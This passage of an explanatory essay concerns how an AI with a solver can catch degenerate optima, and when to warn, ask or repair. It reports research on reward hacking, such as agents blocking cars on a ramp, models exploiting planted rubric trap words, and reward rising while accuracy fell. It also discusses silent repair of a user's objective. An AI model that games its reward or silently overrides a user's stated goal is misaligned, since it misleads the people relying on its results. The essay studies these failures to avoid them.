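In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. In one problem, a constraint required a sum to be at least 23.4, and errors of 0.01% could make the solution fall short by 450% of that amount. Such small errors can have this effect only because the terms in the sum nearly cancel out, and their absolute values must add up to about a million.

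Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then found solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1%, ten times as large. These were never more than 1% worse on the objective, so, as with the phone, a serious weakness in the optimum could be fixed with little loss. The test problems aren't a random sample of what people ask for, so 13 in 90 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary plans are this fragile. But an AI can run the same check on any linear program. It needs to know almost nothing about the user to interpret the result, because practically everyone wants a plan that still works if a measurement is off by one part in ten thousand.

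### When a stronger optimizer changes the plan

The methods so far change the problem and solve each version exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead kept a flawed objective fixed and made the optimizer stronger. They trained AI agents to manage simulated traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin and play a video game, using nine flawed objectives across these tasks, and scored the agents on the true ones. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

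In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the stated objective was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

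Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Later research on language models has found both sudden and gradual declines. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained to satisfy an AI evaluator rose at first, then dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of exploitation and found that they emerged gradually, at very different points in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that models scored well on a visible objective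 and badly on a hidden safety objective even before further training, and that training on the visible score widened the gap.

The decline can be easy to misdiagnose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. When training later collapsed, the developers blamed a limit on answer length and doubled it, but training collapsed again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. Under those conditions, if quality has risen and then started to fall, further optimization won't help. The theorem doesn't predict how steep the fall will be.

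All this evidence comes from training AI systems, but it also suggests that past success with an objective, a common reason for trusting it, is weak evidence about what an exact solver will return. A manager might have planned by hand for years to close the most tickets and never had a bad result, perhaps because nobody considered leaving the phone unanswered, an option a solver could select.

### What isn't in the model

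Sensitivity analysis varies what is already in the model, so it can't reveal a consideration that the model leaves out. For the help desk, it can show that the plan has zero phone hours and that adding one would mean one fewer ticket handled, but not that callers will be angry. If the manager had mentioned only email and chat, phone hours wouldn't be a variable, and no search could add them to the plan.

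The building manager's heating schedule has the same gap. A search for alternatives would produce schedules with some weekend heating and give the cost of each, but the model doesn't include pipe temperature, so the search wouldn't show that the cheaper schedules freeze the pipes.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a structure of thin bars to be as rigid as possible under one specified load. A different load, only 1% as large, could strain it 17 times as much. Scaling the specified load up or down would not have revealed this. To find this weakness, an engineer had to know that real structures also experience small forces from other directions. A design that allowed for those forces was only 0.2% less rigid under the original load.

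Most of the extremes an AI could report are also harmless. Stigler's optimal diet leaves out 72 of the 77 foods, each with its own reduced cost, but few people would miss any particular one. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) addresses this by asking the people affected what they care about and using their answers to steer the search. Otherwise the alternatives may differ only in ways that don't matter to anyone.

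A sharp drop in score away from the optimum is not evidence that the optimum is good, either. The 500 gallons of vinegar accounted for more than two tons of Dantzig's score, and the rest of the menu could have added only a few pounds. Unless his data contained another such error, every menu within 5% of the best score would have included more than 470 gallons of vinegar. An AI that looked only for improvements that barely lowered the score would have found none and might have given no warning.

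### A procedure for an AI with a solver

Together, these methods suggest the following routine:

1. Solve the problem and record the best score.
2. Describe the solution in a few quantities that the user would recognize, such as hours per channel or spending per supplier, and note which are at zero or at a limit.
3. Look for shadow prices and reduced costs that are implausible or surprisingly small.
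4. Add a constraint that keeps the score within 1% of the best, then find the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Repeat with 5%.
5. Run Hop, Skip and Jump once or twice to look for combinations that the previous step missed.
6. Change the uncertain numbers by realistic amounts, check whether the original solution still satisfies the constraints, and solve again.
7. Decide which of the extremes the user might object to, and find the cheapest solution that avoids each one, even if it falls outside the margin.

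With ten quantities and two margins, the fourth step takes 40 runs of the solver, which is well under a second of computing for a problem the size of Stigler's. One run of Neumann and Brown's model took 6.5 hours on average, so an AI would have to test only a few quantities that seemed likely to matter. If some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many vans to buy, ordinary shadow prices don't apply, and the AI should change each limit and solve again.

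The seventh step depends on information the solver doesn't have. The other six narrow down what the AI has to consider and show how much worse each alternative scores on the stated objective.

An AI answers many requests without running a solver, such as a tourist's request for the itinerary that fits the most museums into two days. It can still imitate the procedure by writing the best plan it can, identifying what that plan gives up, and writing a second plan that keeps it. Suppose each museum takes an hour, including the walk to the next one, and the tourist has ten hours a day. The best plan visits 20 museums and leaves no time to eat. Adding an hour for lunch each day lowers the total to 18, a 10% reduction.

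Real museums vary in size and distance, and without a solver the AI can't be sure that either plan is the best of its kind, so it should present the difference between them as an estimate. When the estimate would affect the decision, the AI can often write out part of the problem, such as the route and opening hours, and solve it exactly.

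## Checking a solution against what the user probably meant

A solver's output can show that a help-desk plan leaves the phone unanswered, but not whether the manager would mind. To judge that, an AI needs some idea of what the user wants beyond what they wrote, which it can get partly from the request itself and partly from general knowledge of what people want.

### The stated objective as evidence

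*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI treat a written objective as evidence of what its author wants, not as the definition of it. People write objectives with particular situations in mind, so an objective is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may be no evidence of what they want in others.

In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her objective has no penalty for lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the objective literally, it may drive straight in.

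The robot can instead work out how likely each possible true objective is:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote down for features such as travel time and grass crossed, and w is a candidate for the weights she really has. M is the setting she had in mind, and φ̃ is the average amount of each feature in the behavior that w̃ produces there, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behavior is if w is what she wants. P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and β is how skilled she is at writing objectives. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective she could have written. Dividing by it makes w more probable only if w̃ leads to better behavior, judged by w, than the alternatives would.

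Suppose a commuter asks for "the shortest drive to work" but could have asked for "the shortest drive without tolls". Before reading the request, the AI puts the probability that the commuter minds tolls at 50%. If the town has no toll roads, both requests produce the same drive, so the AI learns nothing from the wording and the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose the shortest drive does use a toll road, β is 1, and the right request is worth two units more than the wrong one. A commuter who minds tolls would ask for "the shortest drive to work" only 12% of the time, compared with 88% for one who doesn't, so the probability that this commuter minds tolls falls to 12%.

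Leaving something out of an objective is evidence that the user doesn't care about it only if it would have mattered in the situations the user pictured. Alice pictured no lava, so her objective is equally consistent with any weight she might put on lava. Dantzig presumably pictured ordinary dinners when he chose his measure of fullness. No ordinary dinner contains 200 bouillon cubes, so his objective was no evidence that he would accept them.

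If the robot maximized the average score over all the candidate objectives, it would treat the average weight on lava as certainly correct. If lava seemed as likely to be good as bad, that average would be zero, and the robot would drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample some candidates and choose the route whose lowest score under any of them was highest.

They tested this on grid maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the designer's objective relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer what the designer wanted from behavior planned on the sorted map, which was harder to match with a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

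Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot this cautious also avoids pleasant surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions instead. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues did this by having the designer compare possible objectives, which worked substantially better in new environments than inference alone.

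For an ordinary request, the inference is the useful part because it identifies where the objective gives no guidance. In those places, the answer depends on P(w), the AI's prior beliefs about what people want. The 2017 robot had almost no such beliefs about lava, but a language model has read a great deal about what people eat, how they heat buildings and what they complain about.

### Putting the solution into plain words

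One way to use that knowledge is to restate the solution in plain words and ask whether anyone would carry it out. The problem with x₂₁₂ = 500 is easy to miss in solver output, but it becomes obvious when the line is restated as "drink 500 gallons of vinegar."

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Opt-Verifier*, built a system that includes this step. A language model first identifies the type of problem and lists the rules that usually come with it, including any that the description leaves out. It then writes the mathematical model, which goes through two checks:

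- In the structure check, one copy of the language model translates the mathematical model back into a list of its parts, and another compares this with the first list.
- In the solution check, one copy explains the solver's answer in words, and another looks for logical or mathematical errors in the explanation.

A final step uses the comments to revise the model.

In one problem, engineers want to move as much water as possible through canals linking nine reservoirs. A language model working without the checks limited the flow in each canal but left out the rule that water leaving a middle reservoir must first have entered it, so the optimal solution was to run every canal at full capacity. The structure check can catch this because every textbook version of the problem includes that rule, and the solution check can catch it because some reservoirs release more water than they receive.

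Liu and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks with 785 problems, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The system's accuracy averaged 64.3%, compared with 32.7% when the same model answered directly. On diet problems, the system reached 82%, compared with 27% for step-by-step reasoning alone.

The benchmarks contain many mistakes. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, found errors in at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt. Opt-Verifier scored 96.5% on NL4Opt and 86.0% on a cleaned version, still well above the 61.2% for simply answering.

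Because these benchmarks check only the optimal value, adding a sensible limit on bran to a diet problem that didn't mention one could have counted as an error.

The solution check has a similar limit. Its prompt instructs a language model to check whether the solution is optimal, meaning that no better solution exists and that this one meets the constraints in the description. The vinegar menu meets both conditions. The model might still object to the vinegar, since the prompt also mentions "logical coherence", but it isn't told to check whether the user would want the result. An AI looking for degenerate optima needs to check that directly.

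Specific amounts make such questions easier to answer. In *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026), the solver produces example values just inside, exactly at and just beyond each constraint, and a language model judges whether each example fits the description. In the paper's timber-trading problem, faulty code divided a storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, so it rejected any inventory above 20. A language model might overlook the stray division, but it can easily tell that an inventory of 21 should be allowed.

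The method tests only constraints that are already in the model, so it would never have produced an example about Dantzig's missing salt limit. But an AI could ask the same kind of question about the extremes that sensitivity analysis finds. It is easier for a user to say whether they would eat two pounds of bran in a day than whether their list of constraints is complete.

### Separate auditors for separate parts

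OptArgus, which Li and colleagues built around their list of 83 modeling errors, splits the audit among specialists. One checks the objective, another the decision variables, another the constraints, and another whether the code matches the mathematics. A coordinator selects the specialists each case needs. The system then merges their findings, removes duplicates and ranks the rest, or reports nothing if none remain.

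Li and colleagues compared it with a single auditor that used the same language model and the same list of errors but did everything in one pass. They used 484 models that experts had confirmed as correct, 1,266 with one deliberate error each, and 6,292 that 13 language models wrote and experts then labeled. F1 in the last row is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the flawed models and raises few false alarms.

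| | Single auditor | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models with no findings | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Deliberate errors whose exact type it ranked first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 on models written by AI | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The biggest improvement was in false alarms. The single auditor reported errors in more than half of the correct models, and OptArgus in about one in seven. Part of this improvement came from the ranking step and from extra instructions telling the specialists not to report an error when their own evidence showed none.

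OptArgus examines the description, the mathematical model and the code, but not the solution. If Dantzig's model matched his request, OptArgus should report no problems, even though the solution would still include the vinegar.

### Exploiting a rubric, then rewriting it

Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has a language model use its own bad answer to find the flaw in its instructions. The method has four steps:

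1. The model answers a request under a rubric, which is a written set of grading criteria.
2. It explains why its answer is good according to the rubric.
3. It rewrites the rubric, with the answer and the explanation in view.
4. It answers again under the new rubric.

In the writing tests, Gallego hid a fake piece of grading code in each rubric. According to the code, any text containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant" in a review of the film *Zootopia*, would get the maximum score. Five models used the word in 59% of their first answers and 3.2% of their final ones, and the quality of the writing held steady or improved. Simply telling them not to exploit the rubric left the average at 42%. In the coding tests, two agents were given a hidden instruction to end every text with a question. The rate at which they followed it fell from 69% to zero, though each agent did only eight tasks.

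The large drop may have occurred because the models were obeying a note in the fake code, not because they recognized a flaw. In the writing tests, that note marked the code as internal and not for release, and the third step asked for a version of the rubric for other language models to use.

Gallego also points out that real flaws are often subtler than planted ones. A trap word is an extra line that looks out of place, and deleting it fixes the rubric. The flaw in Dantzig's list of constraints was a missing limit, so there was nothing to delete.

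The second step could still help with degenerate optima. An honest explanation of why the vinegar menu scores so well would be that it contains two tons of vinegar, which is counted as solid food in the data. Even someone who had never looked at the data could see the problem from that explanation. The third step is riskier because the AI might rewrite the user's objective without mentioning it, which would be a silent repair.

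### When the unusual answer is right

The main objection to all these checks is that exact optimization is most valuable when its answer surprises people. An AI that rejects whatever looks abnormal will steer users back toward what they would have done anyway. NASA's bent-wire antenna and Stigler's bean diet would both have looked abnormal, but they were what the user wanted.

An AI may also replace the user's aim with a more common one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that could follow unusual instructions but overrode them in favor of familiar patterns. For example, when given a simplified card-guessing puzzle, some assumed a more complicated version with two cards. A model that does this might respond to Stigler's request with a cheap, varied diet that he never asked for.

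Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, object that systems like Opt-Verifier and OptArgus use one language model to certify another's work, so the two share blind spots. They propose tests that rely on the solver instead. If the problem description includes a budget, raising it should never make the best score worse. If every requirement is set to zero, a plan that only meets requirements should cost nothing. An optimization model that fails such a test has misused a number from the description.

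Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error and raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of those correct models. It changed a number drastically and raised an alarm if the best score moved by less than 5%, which can also happen in a correct model when a limit has slack.

But the tests can avoid false alarms only because they check nothing beyond what the description says. Dantzig's diet model would pass, since it used every number as he intended. To detect an omitted consideration, an AI has to guess at something the user didn't write, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Li and Hai warn that false alarms can lead an AI to "repair" models that were correct. An AI can therefore be less certain when it raises a doubt than when it changes the problem, because an unnecessary warning takes only a moment to read, while an unnecessary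 repair can leave the user with the wrong answer.

The wording of the question also matters. "Is this a normal diet?" has the same answer for Stigler and Dantzig, but "Would this person do this, given what they said it was for?" does not, because Stigler wanted to know a minimum cost and Dantzig wanted a diet to eat. It may also help to have the AI make the best case that the user does want the strange result. That case is strong for the antenna, because the engineers had listed their requirements and planned to test the design, and very weak for the vinegar.

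### Leaving a strange objective alone

Li and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They instruct OptArgus's objective auditor not to replace a stated "minimize" with a "maximize" that makes more business sense, unless the text clearly contradicts the stated direction. They also tell it that "unusual objectives are still valid if the text literally states them."

When deciding which problem to solve, an AI should take the stated objective literally. Suppose an airline analyst asks for the schedule that minimizes profit, to see how much damage a badly planned week could do. If the AI maximizes profit instead, the analyst gets a plausible schedule and may not notice the switch. If a shop owner types "minimize profit" but means "minimize cost", a literal answer is a plan that loses as much money as possible, and the owner will probably spot the mistake at once. The user is therefore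 more likely to notice an error when the AI answers literally than when it silently changes the objective. This argument is weaker if the AI carries out the plan before anyone has looked at it.

The rule is less helpful for deciding what to tell the user. OptArgus can report either an error or nothing, and a strange objective that the model has copied faithfully isn't an error. The constraint auditor is even instructed to usually stay silent if its reasoning depends on phrases like "might imply". That makes sense for an auditor looking for definite mistakes, but doubts about a degenerate optimum usually rely on such phrases, because the AI is guessing at something the user left unsaid.

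Li and colleagues also instruct the coordinator not to invent missing business rules, but to record an explicit assumption when a description is incomplete. This suggests that an AI serving the shop owner could solve the problem as written and state its assumption: "I assumed you really want the lowest profit, which means selling everything at a loss."

### Before solving and after

An AI can compare a request with what the user probably meant, either before solving the problem, after finding a solution, or both. Opt-Verifier does both, and Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy with each check removed.

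| Accuracy (%) | NL4Opt | Mamo ComplexLP | ComplexOR | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 96.5 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 45.0 |
| No structure check | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.4 | 29.0 |
| No solution check | 91.8 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |

Each check improved results on every benchmark. The structure check helped most on IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, where removing it lowered the score by 16 points and removing the solution check lowered it by 4. These are gains in formulating problems correctly, so they're only indirect evidence about degenerate optima.

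Checking before solving helps an AI find rules that usually apply to a type of problem. An AI that knows about heating might ask about frost protection as soon as the building manager requests the cheapest schedule. Frost protection would be hard to think of after solving, because a schedule with the heating off all weekend looks ordinary.

An early check can also find a missing rule that doesn't affect the current solution. Suppose a school's scheduling model omits the rule that no teacher may supervise two rooms at once. This term's best schedule may happen to avoid clashes, so checking the solution would find nothing wrong, but the same model could produce a clash next term.

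However, an AI can't ask about everything in advance. It would have had to ask Dantzig how much he could eat of each of some 500 foods, nearly all of which would never have appeared on the menu. Once it has a solution, it needs to ask only about the few foods included. The solution also reveals possibilities that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand, such as consuming 500 gallons of vinegar.

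Checking a solution afterwards finds only the problems in that solution. When Dantzig limited bran, the next menu had molasses instead, so an AI should repeat the check after every change. It should also make sure that a new rule doesn't exclude too much. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) describes a method that tests a generated program on one solution it should accept and on others it should reject, each of which breaks a single rule. If Dantzig had added a limit on fiber, an AI could have checked that it allowed a few dinners he liked and excluded the two-pound bran menu.

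Neither kind of check adds much computing. In Opt-Verifier, the structure check used about 470 to 660 tokens per problem and the solution check about 300 to 520, while writing and debugging the code took between 2,100 and 3,500. The greater burden is on the user, who has to read whatever the AI reports.

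## When a warning is the right response

Suppose an AI has found the help-desk plan that closes the most tickets, but the plan leaves the phone unanswered, and the AI suspects the manager won't like that. It can hand over the plan without comment, add some phone hours without telling the manager, or hand over the plan with a warning. If it noticed the problem early enough, it could also have asked the manager about callers before working out a plan.

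### Four responses

Saying nothing suits a user who knows exactly what they asked for, as Stigler did, and it keeps the output predictable. The Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, notes that some developers feed a model's output straight into an application, which typically needs a precise format. An extra sentence about callers could break the program that reads the rota.

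If the AI stays silent, the user has to notice the problem. Dantzig noticed the vinegar because his wife had to cook the menu. A column of zeros in a 60-row spreadsheet is easier to miss. If the user overlooks it, a caller will be the first to find the problem.

Silent repair is more reasonable than its name suggests, because people fill in the gaps in each other's requests all the time. A passenger who asks a taxi driver for the fastest way to the station expects the driver to stop at red lights without mentioning it. With silent repair, the help-desk manager would get a plan they'd probably like and have nothing extra to read.

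But the manager couldn't tell what had happened. If the AI adds ten phone hours and presents 190 tickets as the most the team can close, the manager may report that false limit to head office. If another team already covers the phones, the team needlessly closes ten fewer tickets a week. And when someone puts the same objective into a spreadsheet next month and gets 200, nobody can explain the difference. The taxi driver's case is different because everyone knows the rule about red lights, and the passenger isn't relying on a number that the driver has changed.

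A warning takes seconds to read and leaves the choice with the manager. But people who see many warnings stop reading them. A warning can also come too late. If the model takes six hours to solve, the manager would rather have heard about the phones before the run started.

Asking first makes most sense when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work or cause irreversible damage. But work stops until the user replies, and the AI has to guess which problems will come up. Users would soon switch to a spreadsheet if an assistant asked about phones, lunch breaks, holidays and languages before drawing up every rota.

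### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI has revised its guidance on these choices. The October 2025 version told the model to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It said that when a user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean toward asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

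In the same version, OpenAI told the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and to avoid trivial questions. That default would have helped Dantzig, who could presumably tolerate about as much bran as the average person, but it would have led the model to misjudge Stigler until he explained what he wanted. OpenAI also compared the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

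A new version of the Model Spec followed on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models increasingly need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the most relevant passage, which criticizes a model that follows instructions only literally, because it fails in cases its users didn't fully anticipate. The passage also criticizes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it substitutes its own judgment for the user's.

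Under the new version, the model should consider how the user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and raise those consequences when appropriate, rather than read the objective purely literally or repair it silently. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In the help desk example, the AI may predict that the manager will want phone cover, and should say so, but the manager still has to choose it.

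*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German IT professionals, describes a related Model Spec rule on using context. In unclear, sensitive or expensive cases, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

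The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put the instruction to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, at the "root" level, which users can't override. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version moves it to the "user" level, so a user can switch it off. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects. Under a related rule that is still at the root level in the 2026 version, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

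Switching off a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) contrasts these defaults with tone and style, which the model can adjust based on context. A manager who writes terse messages therefore hasn't told the AI not to mention side effects. In any case, the examples OpenAI gave in 2025 are actions the model takes itself, such as deleting files, sending emails and spending money. An unanswered phone results from a plan the manager carries out, so the rules on side effects matter more for agents than for advice.

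In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Claude would be reading the request too literally if it handed over the email-only plan without comment, and too liberally if it changed the plan to staff the phones without saying so.

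Neither document settles the hard cases. A phrase like "when appropriate" doesn't specify how likely regret has to be before the model mentions it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. The bill-paying agent seems to be one, since changed bank details are a classic sign of fraud and almost anyone would want the agent to check. The documents also describe intended behavior more than actual behavior. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

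### The engineer's duty to speak up

Engineers had a similar rule long before language models existed. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, requires them to tell a client or employer when they believe a project won't succeed. An engineer who expects a bridge to be useless because no road leads to it must tell the client, even if the client's drawings specify that location. The client then decides what to do, because the duty to warn doesn't authorize the engineer to build the bridge somewhere else.

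The comparison with an engineer supports warning over both silence and silent repair, but it isn't exact. An engineer may work with a client for months and learn what the client wants, while an AI may know only two sentences about the help desk. The engineer's duty to warn also starts only when the engineer believes the project will fail, which suggests a probability above one half. An AI should warn at a much lower probability, because its warning takes only seconds to read.

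The code also requires engineers to notify their client or employer, and any other appropriate authority, when someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. OpenAI's 2025 guidance, however, said its models shouldn't blow the whistle on their own initiative. This disagreement rarely matters for degenerate optima, because the user would reject those solutions and so telling the user is usually enough.

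### A threshold for warning

An AI has to decide how likely the user must be to reject the optimum before it warns them. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats a similar question as a comparison of expected losses. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between. The boundaries depended on how bad it would be to act wrongly, fail to act or interrupt the user.

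The same approach works for warnings. Five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the user would reject the optimum.
- L is the loss if they use a bad optimum anyway.
- s is the share of that loss that a warning averts, on average.
- c is the cost of a warning, mostly the time to read it.
- k is the cost of asking a question and waiting for the answer.

Assume for simplicity that the answer to a question prevents the whole loss. The expected costs are then:

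| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | pL |
| Warn | c + p(1 − s)L |
| Ask first | k |

Warning is cheaper than silence when c + p(1 − s)L < pL, which simplifies to:

p > c/(sL)

Asking is cheaper than warning when k < c + p(1 − s)L, or:

p > (k − c)/((1 − s)L)

Suppose the help-desk manager would spend two hours apologizing and rescheduling after a bad rota, so L is 120 minutes. A warning takes half a minute to read and averts 80% of the loss on average, because some managers skim past it. A question takes 30 minutes, mainly because the manager is in a meeting when it arrives. Warning is then worthwhile when p is above 0.5/96, or about 0.5%. Asking is never better than warning, because p would have to be above 29.5/24, which is more than 100%.

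Now suppose the loss is 6,000 minutes (100 hours), which is plausible if a heating schedule bursts the pipes, and the other numbers stay the same. Warning is worthwhile at almost any probability, and asking is worthwhile when the probability is above 29.5/1,200, or about 2.5%. An AI that knows the building is in a cold country and hasn't been told about any frost protection should probably ask.

These estimates can be rough and still be useful. With L at 120 minutes, the AI should warn if it puts the chance of rejection at either 5% or 50%, so it doesn't have to tell those apart. It must still distinguish 5% from 0.05%, which is harder because nobody has much experience judging probabilities that small.

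The rule doesn't account for the chance that a warning can lead someone to abandon a plan that was right for them. Suppose this happens to 1% of users who would have been happy with the optimum, and each loses 120 minutes as a result. A false alarm then wastes an average of 1.2 more minutes, and the threshold rises from about 0.5% to about 1.7%. A vague warning is more likely to have this effect than one that gives the manager the exact cost of phone cover.

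Silent repair fits the same framework. Let M be the loss to a user who wanted the exact optimum and unknowingly got something else. A note explaining the change costs c and averts a share s of that loss. The probability that the user wanted the original is 1 − p, so adding the note pays when:

1 − p > c/(sM)

If M is also 120 minutes, keeping quiet about a repair makes sense only if the AI is more than 99.5% sure that the user would have rejected the original. It might be that sure about a delivery plan that leaves every van parked. But the user can read "assuming every parcel has to arrive" in about three seconds, so the AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure before leaving that phrase out. A repair is often a good response if the AI discloses it, but the case for keeping it secret is weak.

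### When people stop reading

With L at 120 minutes, the threshold of 0.5% is low enough to be a problem, because an AI that followed the rule would attach a warning to every answer. Of the hypothetical 1,000 requests, 50 have degenerate optima. Forty-five of those optima look strange, as do 95 acceptable ones. Of the 860 that look normal, five are degenerate, or 0.6%. This is above the threshold, so the rule recommends warning about the normal-looking ones too.

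The rule treats each warning independently. But a user who has read 20 pointless warnings is less likely to read the next one, so each false alarm lowers s for later requests. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 requests, in minutes.

| Policy | s | Loss averted | Reading time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only about strange-looking optima | 0.8 | 4,320 | 70 | 4,250 |
| Warn about everything, users stay attentive | 0.8 | 4,800 | 500 | 4,300 |
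| Warn about everything, users stop reading | 0.1 | 600 | 500 | 100 |

Warning about everything saves only 50 minutes more than the selective policy, even if nobody's attention drops. If s falls from 0.80 to below 0.79, the selective policy is better. The last row overstates the reading time, since people who ignore warnings don't spend half a minute on each. But even if they spent no time on them, the net benefit would be only 600 minutes.

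Hospitals have had this problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn about an allergy, an interaction or the dose. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Overriding a false alarm does no harm, so we can't conclude that s is between 4% and 51%. If doctors overrode 90% of alerts and the other 10% included every one that mattered, s would be 100%. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and that reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts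 and kidney function alerts at similar rates (77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney ones.

Most of the allergy alerts were noise, and clinicians were right to dismiss them. Clinicians dismissed the kidney alerts at the same rate, although most of those were worth heeding. These figures don't prove that the allergy alerts caused clinicians to neglect the kidney alerts, but we'd expect this pattern if clinicians had stopped distinguishing between the two.

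*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that rate held, acceptance with five reminders would be about a quarter of what it was with one (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

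People don't ignore every kind of warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Chrome, but 33% in Firefox. The two browsers had different designs and different users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, but it does show that users don't inevitably ignore most warnings.

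The next table shows how much depends on s, with c still at half a minute and k at 30 minutes.

| Loss | s | Warn when p is above | Ask when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.8 | 0.5% | Never |
| 120 minutes | 0.1 | 4% | 27% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.8 | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.1 | 0.08% | 0.5% |

When users stop reading, the AI should warn less and ask more. A question holds up the work until someone answers, so it's harder to ignore than a paragraph under a finished plan. For the help desk, asking is never worthwhile when s is 0.8, but when s is 0.1, it is worthwhile if the chance of rejection is above 27%.

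Warnings can be useful even when people mostly ignore them. Warning is the best of the three responses at some probabilities whenever s is greater than c/k. Here c/k is 1/60, so a warning needs to avert only about 1.7% of the loss. But people can also stop reading questions. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests." If a manager replies "yes, fine" without reading the question, asking it still incurs most of k and brings no benefit.

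The AI should therefore treat the user's attention as something it can use up. It could reserve separate warnings for optima that look likely to fail, and cover remote possibilities with a few words in the answer itself, such as "40 hours of email and none on the phone". A manager who cares about callers has a decent chance of catching that, and it takes only two seconds to read.

### What to put in the warning

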